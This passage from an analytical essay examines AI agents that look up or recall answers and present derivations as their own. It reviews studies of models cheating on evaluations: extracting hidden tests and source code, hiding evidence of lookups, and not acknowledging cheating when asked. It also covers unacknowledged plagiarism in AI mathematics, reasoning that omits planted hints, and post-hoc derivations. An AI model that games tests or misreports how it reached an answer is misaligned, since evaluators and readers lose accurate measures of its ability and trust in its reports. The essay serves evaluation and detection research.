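In a code comment, o3 called this a "shortcut path" and explained how it worked. Anyone who read the code would know that o3 had not solved the problem, so this was reward hacking without laundering. METR detected reward hacking of all kinds in 0.7% of o3's runs on one set of software tasks, but in every run of one AI research task. METR suggests that o3 may have cheated more on the research tasks because it could see exactly how they would be scored.

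Newer models may be less open. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in its standard setup. For example, the model used intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that the model also extracted hidden source code containing information about the expected answer. METR was estimating the length of task, measured by the time it takes a person, that the model could complete half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success.

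The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* adds that the model tried to hide what it had done. This is closer to laundering, but a model that erases evidence of a lookup has not necessarily presented the answer as its own derivation.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers hacking tasks with explicit rules. Every model tried to cheat in some runs. Common methods included searching the internet for solutions and probing the test software to see whether it would leak the answer. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates for the five models ranging from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. When AISI asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious, they didn't consistently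 acknowledge the cheating. They described some of the actions they did acknowledge as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules.

These rates include attacks on other systems and failed attempts, so they can't tell us how often agents obtained answers.

### Memory

Recall is the hardest route to observe, because an agent can remember an answer from training without running a query or opening a file. Researchers have to infer recall from what a model can do when it has no other way to get the answer. The same difficulty arises in research mathematics when a model produces an argument that somebody has already published.

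*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examines whether search agents are searching for answers or only verifying what they already know. In its first experiment, six models answered questions from a version of BrowseComp without search tools. Each model had four tries at each question, and on average the models got 26.1% of the questions right at least once. The best model, MiniMax M2.5, reached 44.5%. The answers are too obscure for blind guessing to explain these scores, although four tries give a model more room for educated guesses.

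The second experiment restored the search tool but removed every document that supported the correct answer. The average fell to 6.2%, so the models did much worse with a useless search tool than with none. *LiveBrowseComp* takes this as a sign that agents use search mainly to confirm their own hypotheses, and go wrong when they find no confirmation. But some of the remaining documents were chosen to mislead, so the agents may also have dropped correct answers because they found plausible wrong ones.

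In a third, more direct analysis, the researchers traced the key information in each search query to where it first appeared. For every model they analysed, more than half of the queries contained information that had first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in anything it had retrieved. When a search returned evidence for the correct answer, the agents used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

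The researchers wrote 335 new questions that depend on obscure facts from the previous 90 days, to separate search from memory. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With tools, the 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. Nine models scored 27 to 36 percentage points lower on the new questions, and the other two, both DeepSeek models, scored 14 and 23 points lower. People solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of the BrowseComp ones, so difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the drop.

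In the medical tests, the agent looked up answers it was supposed to work out. The reverse can happen on BrowseComp, where an agent is supposed to search for the answer but may already know it. An agent would be laundering if it claimed to have found the answer on pages it had only used to confirm it. *LiveBrowseComp* shows agents recalling answers and then checking them, but doesn't examine how they described finding them.

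The closest evidence of laundering from memory comes from forecasting. Researchers want to test models on past events, since waiting for future ones takes months or years, but a model may have learned the outcomes in training. Some have tried telling the model to forget them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, using nine models and 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus.

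For 201 of the questions, the outcome was known before any of the models' training data ended. For the other 276, it became known only after all the training data had ended. Li and colleagues told the models to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023, which was earlier than any of the outcomes. They scored each forecast with the Brier score:

B = (p − y)²

Here p is the probability that the model gave, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The researchers then calculated a gap:

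Δ = average B on the later questions − average B on the earlier questions

If the models had set aside what they knew, Δ would have been close to zero. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap.

Human forecasters on Metaculus did about equally well on both sets, scoring 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones, which suggests that the later questions were not much harder. Li and colleagues also compared two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024. GPT-5.1, whose training data ended before that quarter, scored 0.204. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran later, did better with 0.136, although it was slightly worse than GPT-5.1 on questions that neither model could have known about.

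Reading the models' reasoning would not have exposed this. When Li and colleagues asked the models to write out their reasoning, about 98% of the texts contained no reference to anything after the cutoff, but the gap remained. Models trained specifically to reason had a larger gap than the others (0.097 against 0.067), although slightly more of their texts were free of such references (98.8% against 98.2%).

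Two of the forecasts show the difference between open recall and something nearer to laundering. Asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 100% and wrote that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had already ratified. That broke the instruction, but the source of its confidence was visible. Another Gemini model, asked whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 1, 2024, wrote that such ceasefires are relatively rare, suggested 10–20% as a rough anchor, and then forecast 4%. There was no ceasefire. The model may have had legitimate reasons to go below its anchor, but knowing the outcome would also explain the lower forecast.

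If the remembered outcome did determine that forecast, the case meets all four conditions. The task called for a forecast from earlier knowledge, the deciding information came from memory, and the model presented an argument from historical rates that left that memory out. But Li and colleagues infer the use of memory from differences between average scores, so they can't tell which of the clean-looking forecasts were laundered. Some of the advantage may also have come from knowing about other events after the cutoff rather than the outcome itself.

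## What counts as the agent's own work, and what depends on it

The honest solver of 8051 used Fermat's method but did not invent it. People and language models both reason with things they have learned from others, so if everything learned counted as a source, no agent could do its own work. The definition of laundering must therefore distinguish a method the agent has learned from a solution it recalls.

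Some cases are easy to classify. An agent that remembers that 8051 = 83 × 97 has no work left to do, whereas one that knows Fermat's method still has to find the square that makes it work. Other cases fall in between. An agent might remember how somebody factored 8633 by writing it as 93² − 4², and then change the numbers. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) describe a similar range in research mathematics in *FrontierMath Erdős*. At one end, a model reproduces a solution from its training data. Towards the other, it combines known results and techniques in ways that can amount to legitimate research. They warn that it can be hard to judge where a given solution lies.

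What counts as the agent's own work can't be the same for every task, because it depends on why someone asked the agent to do the work itself. Usually they want to measure the agent's ability, check an answer independently, or give credit for something new.

### Measuring ability

People test an agent mostly to predict how it will do on problems that nobody has solved yet. Suppose an agent can solve 40% of the problems in a test and looks up the answers to half of the rest:

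0.40 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.70

Suppose an agent reports a score of 70% but would score 40% on similar problems with no answers to look up. If it disclosed the lookups, a developer could exclude those answers from the score.

Lookups also make agents seem closer in ability than they are. With the same habit, an agent that can solve 10% of the problems would report 55%, and one that can solve 80% would report 90%. The gap between them would appear to be 35 percentage points instead of 70.

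For this purpose, a learned method counts as the agent's own, because the agent will still have it for the next problem. A recalled solution helps only if the same problem comes up again. The agent that adapted the factoring of 8633 has shown that it can factor numbers just below a perfect square, but not that it would know how to factor other numbers.

Someone who plans to use the agent with a search engine, on problems that others have often already solved, may care more about the 70%. A test for that person wouldn't require the agent's own work, so the lookups would do no harm.

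### Checking an answer independently

A second opinion is worth having only if it could have differed from the first. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and two solvers each get such questions right 90% of the time, with independent errors. The chance that both are right is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The chance that both are wrong is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and in that case they also agree, because there is only one wrong answer to give. When they agree, the probability that they are right is therefore

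0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.81 / 0.82 ≈ 98.8%.

If the second solver copied the first, they always agree, so their agreement leaves the probability that the answer is correct at 90%. Anyone who believes the second solver worked alone will put the risk of error at 1.2% when it is 10%.

Occasional copying does a lot of damage too. If the second solver copies at random half the time, the probability that an agreed answer is right becomes

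(0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.81) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.82) = 0.855 / 0.91 ≈ 94.0%.

The risk of error is then 6%, about five times what it would be with two independent solvers.

Whether one agent's answer is a good check on another's depends on whether the two would make the same mistakes, which has little to do with how much reasoning either did. Suppose one agent works out the factors of 8051 and another looks them up in an old table. The lookup shows no ability, but it is a good check because the table's author had no contact with the first agent. Two agents that both reason honestly can still share an error if they learned the same faulty theorem.

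### Giving credit for something new

Credit for a discovery depends on other people's work as well as the agent's. A mathematician who proves a theorem without knowing that somebody published it decades ago has done real work, but the theorem isn't new. Even when a result is new, its method may not be, so mathematicians cite the work they build on.

First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research mathematics, shows how hard it is to keep these purposes apart. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) wanted to test problem-solving separately from search, because AI systems had become very good at searching the literature. They chose ten questions that they had answered in their own research but never posted online, and published the questions while keeping the answers encrypted.

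Within days, somebody found a solution to one of the First Proof problems online. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, the mathematician Martin Hairer had overlooked a partial proof on his website, and the Wayback Machine, which archives old web pages, had kept a copy. First Proof let AI systems search the internet, so an agent could have found the partial proof, which Hairer thought was private.

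*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer case from the same project. Four AI systems attempted ten new problems, and expert referees graded the results. One problem, from the mathematician Richard Schwartz, resembled one he had already solved in a published paper. Three systems solved the new problem, all by adapting the published proof. Several of the solutions borrowed the paper's phrasing, in places line by line, and reused its special terms and labels without citing it. Abouzaid and colleagues say the same submission from a person would have been flagged for plagiarism.

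These solutions count largely as the systems' own work for measuring ability, because the new problem had no published solution and the systems had to find the right precedent and adapt it correctly. They should not be credited as largely the systems' own, because the central idea was Schwartz's. They also confirm each other less strongly than three unrelated proofs would, since a flaw in the published argument could have carried over into all of them.

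First Proof has since changed its grading. According to *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), referees of the third batch scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. A system that solves a problem can now get full marks for correctness but still lose marks for attribution if it hides where the idea came from.

### The Erdős problems

The largest body of evidence on recall in research mathematics comes from problems that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed throughout his more than 1,500 papers. Thomas Bloom, who co-wrote *FrontierMath Erdős*, collects these problems on a website and marks each one open or solved. "Open" means little more than that a professional mathematician searched the internet for a solution and didn't find one.

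In a chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke reported that GPT-5 had found published solutions to ten problems not marked as solved. This was useful, and nobody was misled because they presented it as a literature search. But it also showed that an AI system could present an old solution to an "open" problem as its own, and that even an expert might not notice.

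Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, took unusual care over this risk. In December 2025 they ran Aletheia, a mathematics agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini Deep Think model, on the 700 problems then marked open. Aletheia includes a component that checks its own proofs, and this left 212 answers that looked potentially correct. Mathematicians found 12 of them too ambiguous to grade, for example because the question was open-ended. They graded the other 200:

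- 137 (68.5%) were fundamentally flawed.
- 63 (31.5%) were technically correct.
- 13 of those 63 (6.5% of the 200) were meaningfully correct, in that they also answered the question Erdős meant to ask.

The other 50 correct answers relied on interpretations that Erdős had not intended, which often made the problems trivial. Feng and colleagues sorted the remaining 13 by their relation to earlier work.

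| Category | Problems | What Aletheia did |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous resolution | 2 | Found the first known solution |
| Partial AI solution | 3 | Found the first known solution to one part of the problem |
| Independent rediscovery | 3 | Found a solution that people later discovered in the literature |
| Literature identification | 5 | Found that the literature already contained a solution |

The first two categories give five results that seemed new. The count was once nine, and it fell because the researchers and outside experts kept finding earlier work, not because they found mistakes. Later accounts put the count at four. Searching for earlier solutions and working out whether each answer addressed the intended problem took more effort than checking the proofs. Feng and colleagues judge that none of the five would make a research paper by itself, and that some are at the level of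 graduate exercises.

For the three rediscoveries, the researchers searched the logs of Aletheia's reasoning to check whether it had taken the solution directly from the earlier work. They found no sign that it had, but the logs don't record what the model learned in training. Feng and colleagues warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which an AI system reproduces something from its training data without attribution.

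The researchers consider problem 1089 a very likely example. Two mathematicians had answered it in passing in a 1981 paper, apparently without knowing that Erdős had asked it. Aletheia's log has no record of it opening that paper but contains many references to the sequel. A different internal model proved a stronger version of problem 75 by essentially the same argument as a 1982 paper, and the researchers found it hard to tell from the logs whether the model had rediscovered the proof or copied it.

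Problem 397 shows why checking the answer doesn't help. It concerns central binomial coefficients, where C(2m, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from 2m. Erdős and a co-author asked whether only finitely many pairs of products of these numbers are equal, if no coefficient appears twice. Aletheia gave a formula that produces infinitely many such pairs, beginning with

C(6, 3) × C(8, 4) × C(100, 50) = C(4, 2) × C(12, 6) × C(98, 49).

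This is easy to confirm, and the result doesn't depend on where the formula came from. C(100, 50) is 3.96 times C(98, 49), and 20 × 70 × 3.96 = 5,544 = 6 × 924.

A combination of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's proof-writing system, Aristotle, later found the same solution. People then noticed that the problem was essentially identical to one from a 2012 test for choosing China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Somebody on an online forum had called it "too easy". Aletheia's solution therefore earns no credit for novelty, and it is good evidence of ability only if Aletheia worked the formula out rather than remembering the contest solution. The agreement between the two systems doesn't help to settle which happened, since both may have learned from the same page.

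Problem 728 is harder to classify. The problem is to determine how large a + b − n can be when a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!. GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle solved it in January 2026, and Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that nobody could find an earlier proof. But *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes how the approach resembles work by Erdős and by Carl Pomerance.

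The proof depends on Ernst Kummer's theorem that the number of times a prime p divides C(2m, m) equals the number of carries when m is added to itself in base p. Pomerance had used this theorem to show that, for any fixed k, n + k divides C(2n, n) for almost all n. The AI proof lets k grow with the logarithm of n and uses a different divisor. After it appeared, Pomerance extended the earlier work and reached similar results. The AI systems therefore proved something new by a method an expert in the area already had.

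Mathematicians track such cases on a community wiki. Jiang and colleagues counted its entries up to June 30, 2026, for problems where AI had worked without significant human involvement. Nobody had identified comparable literature for 57 problems. People found comparable literature afterwards for 24 others, and knew of it beforehand for 37. Roughly three in ten of the solutions that looked new at first therefore had a precedent. The figures are rough because the categories overlap and the wiki includes partial, incorrect and unverified solutions. The count of 57 could also fall as people keep searching the literature.

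AI mathematics probably repeats old work less often than results on the Erdős problems suggest. Feng and colleagues point out that many of the AI solutions to these problems are so simple that they would attract no attention if a person had found them. An easy problem still considered open is more likely than a famous one to have an existing answer that nobody has connected with it.

### Results without a known precedent

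The famous unit distance problem asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that the number grows only slightly faster than n, and mathematicians generally believed this. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture with a construction from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Experts would almost certainly have noticed an earlier published disproof. Quanta Magazine quotes the mathematician Tim Gowers as saying he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, "without any hesitation".

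Bloom had criticised using the website's problems as a benchmark because many were obscure and could be solved with standard techniques. But Adamczewski and Bloom call the AI solutions to this problem and two other well-studied ones a watershed. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) lists later results obtained with AI, including a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. Many mathematicians had tried and failed to settle these questions, so the systems can't have recalled complete solutions.

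The agents may still have recalled a decisive step. In August 2026, OpenAI released results on ten open problems. According to Liu, some specialists thought the model might have taken important ideas from work they had not yet published. The dispute with Steven Miller that month was about a published argument. Either complaint could change who deserves credit for the theorems without casting doubt on the theorems themselves.

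Adamczewski and Bloom test agents on open problems because an agent can't inflate its score by looking up a complete solution if none exists. They gave five models 68 of the most interesting open Erdős problems, with a budget of $300 for each problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3%, and the other four solved none. The models had to write proofs that a computer could check, so the scores may understate what they can do. Adamczewski and Bloom accept that a solution may not contain a significant new idea, because even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to known methods that everyone had missed.

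### Copying without knowing it

People can also mistake a memory for a new idea of their own, which psychologists call cryptomnesia. In 1976, a US court found that George Harrison had subconsciously copied the song "He's So Fine" when writing "My Sweet Lord".

Copyright law permits independent creation. A songwriter who had never heard "He's So Fine" and came up with the same tune would not have infringed its copyright. Infringement depends on where the tune came from but doesn't require an intent to copy, much like the definition of laundering. Patent law is closer to credit for novelty, since an inventor who independently reinvents a published device can't patent it. Neither law settles who deserves credit for a proof. Copyright, for example, protects a proof's wording but not its ideas.

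In copyright cases, courts often infer copying from a close resemblance and evidence that the defendant had access to the original. This inference is weaker for a language model. Its training data may include much of the published literature, so access is nearly always plausible.

Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, argues that outsiders can't tell reasoning from plagiarism while developers keep the training data private, and that the same output is evidence of one or the other depending on whether the data contains a near-duplicate. The first claim is right for obscure results, but for famous problems, decades of expert attention partly make up for the missing data. The second claim goes too far, because a near-duplicate shows only that the model could have recalled the solution, not that it did. A thorough search that found no near-duplicate would be much better evidence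 that the model had worked the solution out.

Mossel also describes how a user can make a false claim of novelty that the model didn't make. The model reports that it searched for the result and didn't find it, and the user then announces the result as new.

Such mistakes can survive expert review, as *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) found with older models. Reviewers in an earlier study had rated AI-written research proposals as more novel than human ones. Gupta and Pruthi instead asked 13 experts to assume plagiarism and look for the sources of 50 AI-written research documents. In 24% of them, the experts found that the method closely matched existing work or borrowed a significant part of it without credit, and the researchers who did that work confirmed this. The study didn't include human proposals, so it doesn't show how they would fare under the same suspicion.

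### Whether only correctness matters

Philosophers of science distinguish between how people arrive at an idea and what supports it. Hans Reichenbach called these the context of discovery and the context of justification in 1938. The chemist August Kekulé, for example, said he arrived at the ring structure of benzene through a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. The daydream is part of the context of discovery and is no evidence about benzene. The chemical evidence for the ring structure, which is part of the context of justification, would be just as good if Kekulé had found the idea in a rival's notebook.

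This suggests an objection to treating laundering as a failure. A laundered derivation misrepresents only how the answer was found. If every step is valid, it supports the answer as well as an honest solver's derivation could. The objection is strongest when a computer has checked the proof. Tao (2026) writes in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that the correctness of such a proof "no longer depends on the reputation or the diligence of its author". The program Adamczewski and Bloom use to check proofs is designed to withstand a submitter who is trying to cheat.

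The objection is right about the theorem, and an engineer who only needs to know whether the theorem is true can ignore where the proof came from. But someone measuring ability is testing a different claim, that the agent can solve problems of this kind. How the agent found the proof belongs to the context of discovery for the theorem, but it is part of the justification for the claim about ability. The formula for problem 397 is equally correct whether Aletheia worked it out or remembered it, but it is good evidence of how Aletheia will do on the next problem only if Aletheia worked it out.

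The objection largely succeeds for independent checking, because a second solver adds almost nothing once a computer has verified every step. But the computer checks only the formal statement it receives, so somebody still has to judge whether that statement captures the intended problem. In the study by Feng and colleagues, 50 of the 63 correct answers addressed the wrong question. If one of two reviewers copies the other's verdict on the statement, the copied review is worth no more than the copied answer in the earlier calculation. Also, most questions people ask agents, such as medical ones, don't have answers that a computer can check.

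Checking a proof also doesn't show who proved the result first. On Christmas morning in 2025, Kevin Barreto, then an undergraduate, announced that GPT-5.2 Pro had solved Erdős problem 333, which he believed was the first that an AI had solved fully autonomously. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had published a resolution in 1977. Aletheia's earlier answer to the same problem also repeated the 1977 argument, but it cited the paper in the last line, so readers knew whom to credit.

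Tao also says discovery matters because mathematicians want to understand proofs and build on them. Authors help by describing their insights and false starts, and even the awkward passages in a paper can show readers where the difficulty lies. An agent that invents a route to its answer could mislead readers about where the difficulty is. This argument against laundering is weaker than the others, because honest authors also polish their proofs until the difficult steps look as easy as the routine ones.

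## How a derivation is built backwards, and whether it can be recognised

An agent that already has an answer still needs a derivation, and for many problems it can calculate one from the answer. The agent that looked up the factors of 8051 needed only their midpoint, 90, and half their difference, 7, to write "note that 8051 = 90² − 7²". The word "note" suggests that it found these numbers by examining 8051 itself.

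This works for any two odd factors, but the result doesn't always look natural. Pomerance also discusses 2041, which is 13 × 157. The midpoint is 85 and half the difference is 72, so an agent that had looked up the factors could write "note that 2041 = 85² − 72²". The line is true, but Fermat's method starts at 46, the first number whose square exceeds 2041, and reaches 85 only on the fortieth attempt. A careful reader would ask where 85 came from. The agent could avoid that question by using trial division, which a sensible solver would have tried anyway, and writing that 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 don't divide 2041 but 13 does.

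On harder problems there may be no natural route to choose. In 1903, the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that

2⁶⁷ − 1 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287.

According to a famous story, which may have grown in the telling, he presented this by multiplying the two numbers on a blackboard and sitting down without a word. Anyone can check the multiplication, but it gives no hint of how to find the factors. The backward construction still works, and produces

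2⁶⁷ − 1 = 381,015,982,504² − 380,822,274,783².

Fermat's method would need about 369 billion attempts to get there, so nobody would believe that a solver had just noticed it.

*How Cole factored 2^67*, an online draft on the history of the problem, describes how Cole actually found the factors, by building on the work of a German schoolteacher, Paul Seelhoff. The method was to collect facts that restrict which primes could divide 2⁶⁷ − 1. For example, (2³⁴)² is 2 more than twice 2⁶⁷ − 1, so every prime factor of 2⁶⁷ − 1 leaves a remainder of 1 or 7 when divided by 8. That rules out about half of all primes, and each further fact of this kind rules out more. An agent that had looked up Cole's factors could verify them in a moment, but to fake the search it would have to know the method and carry out much of the calculation.

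### Valid steps and bent steps

The backward derivations of 8051 and 2041 are valid, but a model can also falsify a step to make a derivation reach the desired result. Suppose the web page misprinted the factors of 8051 as 81 and 97. The midpoint is then 89 and half the difference is 8, but 89² − 8² = 7,857. An agent that trusted the page would have to include a false step to reach 8051, and a reader who checked the arithmetic would catch it.

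Models also change steps to fit a correct answer. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, trained small models on mathematics problems with the correct answer in the prompt, disguised as the problem's ID number. One problem asked how many ways there are to shelve seven books if certain books must stand together and others must not. The answer is 48. The model's reasoning concluded that 2! × 2! × 3! × 4 = 48, where n! means the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. The left side actually equals 96, so the model had the right answer without a calculation that led to it.

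In one experiment, a model chose an intermediate value to fit the answer it had been given. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts the experiment, which Jack Lindsey and colleagues published in 2025. The prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a suggestion that the answer was 4. The model wrote out several steps ending in 4, including one that gave the value of a cosine as 0.8. Lindsey and colleagues traced which parts of the model's internal computation influenced which others. They found that the model had started from the suggested 4 and worked out that the cosine would need to be 4/5, or 0.8, although its written steps presented the 0.8 as leading to the 4.

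A judge can find a bent step. But an agent bends steps only when it can't construct valid ones, so this kind of evidence should become rarer as agents get better at mathematics.

### Hints that models don't mention

Most of the evidence on how often a model's stated reasoning omits what determined its answer comes from experiments with planted hints. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that favours one option. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

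Miles Turpin and colleagues established the approach in 2023. In one experiment, they arranged the examples in the prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked the option in that position for the new question, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and justified whatever option they had picked. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint to test models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

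These were only two models, so Young (2026) repeated the experiment in *Lie to Me* with 12 open models and 498 questions from two exam sets. Every hint pointed to a wrong option, and Young counted a model as influenced only if it switched to that option. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning had openly relied on the hint. The table covers the five kinds of hint that Young added as text.

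| What the hint said | Influenced answers | Share that acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this was the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata listed this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expected this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Somebody had obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

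Overall, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases, with rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models didn't consistently acknowledge it more often than smaller ones.

The measured rate at which models acknowledge hints varies with the experiment and the method of classifying answers, so no single figure here should be treated as the general rate. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of hints in Young's experiment, nearly twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young's hints were more explicit, and the model or the standard for acknowledgement may also have differed. A second method of classifying the same answers raised Young's overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%.

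Young also found a difference between the models' reasoning and their answers that bears more directly on laundering. Words associated with each hint, such as "professor" or "grader", appeared in about 87.5% of the private reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the answers presented to the user. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young interprets the gap as models suppressing what they had recognised. Some of it could be brevity, since an answer is usually much shorter than the reasoning. Either way, a judge who sees only the answer would rarely learn about the hint from most of these models.

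An important difference from laundering is that the hints in Young's experiments were wrong, whereas the answer on a web page is usually right. A model with a right answer can argue from the evidence alone, but one that adopts a wrong answer has to argue against the evidence, which may push it to mention the hint as a reason.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to treating reasoning as unfaithful whenever it doesn't mention a hint. A model's internal computation is too large to write out in full, so any written account omits some of it. They argue that leaving out a hint may therefore make the reasoning incomplete without making it false. In some of the models they tested, more than half of the reasoning texts flagged by the hint test counted as faithful on other measures.

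This is a good objection to using hint experiments as a general measure of whether written reasoning matters, but it is a much weaker defence of a laundering agent. If the task was to factor 8051 unaided, the agent can't leave out the web page for brevity, because the omission misleads the judge about whether the agent did the work itself.

### Answers fixed before the reasoning begins

A model can reach an answer before it writes the derivation, even if nobody supplied the answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested whether a model's answer is present in its activations before it writes any reasoning. They gave five small models four kinds of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sport was plausible or whether a conclusion followed from its premises.

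For each model and task, the researchers recorded the activations just before the reasoning started. They averaged these over the questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted:

w = (average for "yes") − (average for "no")

The result, w, is a direction in the space of activations. On a new question, the more closely the activations line up with w, the more likely a "yes" should be. This is a simple form of probe, a tool for reading specific information from activations. Researchers often score probes by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case gets a higher value than a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

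On three of the four tasks, the AUC was above 0.9 for nearly every model. On the fourth, logical deduction, it ranged from 0.69 to 0.88. Written reasoning also helped the most on that task. For example, it raised the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B from 65.4% to 89.6%, but barely changed its accuracy at spotting anachronisms, where the AUC was 0.999. The models seem to have worked out the logic problems at least partly while writing their reasoning, and to have mostly settled the easier questions beforehand.

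A probe might detect something that accompanies the answer without influencing it. To test this, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of w to the activations while the model wrote its reasoning. This often reversed the answer, and it did so more often than an equally large change in an unrelated direction. They also tested a reasoning model, which was much harder to steer, so the result may not apply to the agents people now use.

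The steered models distorted their derivations in two ways. Sometimes they invented a premise. In one sports question, a model that had answered correctly before steering wrote that Lionel Messi, the footballer, was a basketball player, which made its new answer reasonable. At other times they stated only true premises and drew a conclusion that didn't follow. The researchers had steered the models towards wrong answers, so no sound argument for those answers existed.

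None of this was laundering, because the models produced the early answers by processing the question themselves, without a source. A chess player does much the same when they see the right move at once and then explain it. But the findings show that models can write a post-hoc derivation without being told to, and *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) reports similar behaviour without any planted hint or interference. When asked to compare the release dates of two films, Claude 3.7 Sonnet contradicted itself by answering "yes" whichever way round the question was put. On hard problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, models sometimes used plainly illogical shortcuts.

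A model may also describe a standard method that it didn't use. Barez and colleagues describe another experiment by Lindsey and colleagues, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Part of the model's computation resembled looking up the sum of two numbers near 36 and 60. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one, as a school textbook would. The model may have had no access to its actual method, so an agent can wrongly describe how it solved a problem even when it has no looked-up answer to hide.

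### Reading the text

A judge usually has only the text to go on. Wang and colleagues tested how well a language model could tell, from the text alone, whether another model had exploited an answer in its prompt. To find out which responses depended on that answer, they replaced it with a wrong one and checked whether the model being judged failed.

They scored the reader with F1, which combines the share of its accusations that were right (P) with the share of real cases that it caught (R):

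F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

In an experiment on mathematics problems with a small model, the reader's F1 levelled off at about 0.7. The reader relied mostly on logical errors like the one in the book problem. On programming tasks, where the prompt contained a solution and told the model to disclose any use of it, F1 stayed below 0.1. The model's reasoning explained the copied program well enough to look like real work. Larger readers did better, but stronger models were harder to catch because their reasoning contained fewer mistakes.

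In a variation, the researchers made the hints harder to use by replacing a number such as "12" with a calculation such as 3 × 3 + 3. Models took longer to learn to exploit these hints, and the reader found the cases easier to spot because the models had to do the calculation in their written reasoning. A search agent that has to piece an answer together from several pages may leave similar traces in its chain of thought, though it can still leave them out of the derivation it submits.

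A reader needs no special access to a derivation's text to find steps that were distorted to reach the answer. But if the steps are valid, as in the derivation of 8051, even the best reader will find no sign in them that the answer was looked up.

### How early the answer is available

Wang and colleagues propose another test that doesn't depend on mistakes in the text. If a model takes its answer from the prompt, it should be able to give that answer long before its written reasoning reaches it. Their method, TRACE, cuts the reasoning off at various points, forces the model to answer immediately, and records how often the answer earns the reward. In mathematics, they sampled five answers at each point.

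The TRACE score is the area under the curve of that success rate plotted against the share of the reasoning that remains. A model that can answer correctly from the start scores close to 1, and one that needs nearly all of its reasoning scores close to 0. The researchers used the same model's average score before training to decide what counts as suspicious.

On the mathematics problems where the reader had levelled off at an F1 of about 0.7, TRACE came close to 1. On the programming tasks it stayed at about 0.6, compared with less than 0.1 for the reader. TRACE also exposed a model that had appeared to correct itself while counting certain triangles formed by the corners of a cube. The model wrote down a wrong intermediate result and then changed to the right answer, 24, but it could already give 24 when the researchers cut its reasoning short.

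In the factoring problem, an investigator could cut off the working after "the next square above 8051 is 8100" and ask for the factors. An agent with the web page in its context would answer at once, while most honest solvers would still have to subtract. But a solver who is quick at mental arithmetic may already have seen that the difference is 49, and an agent that could factor 8051 before writing anything would get a high score without having looked up the answer.

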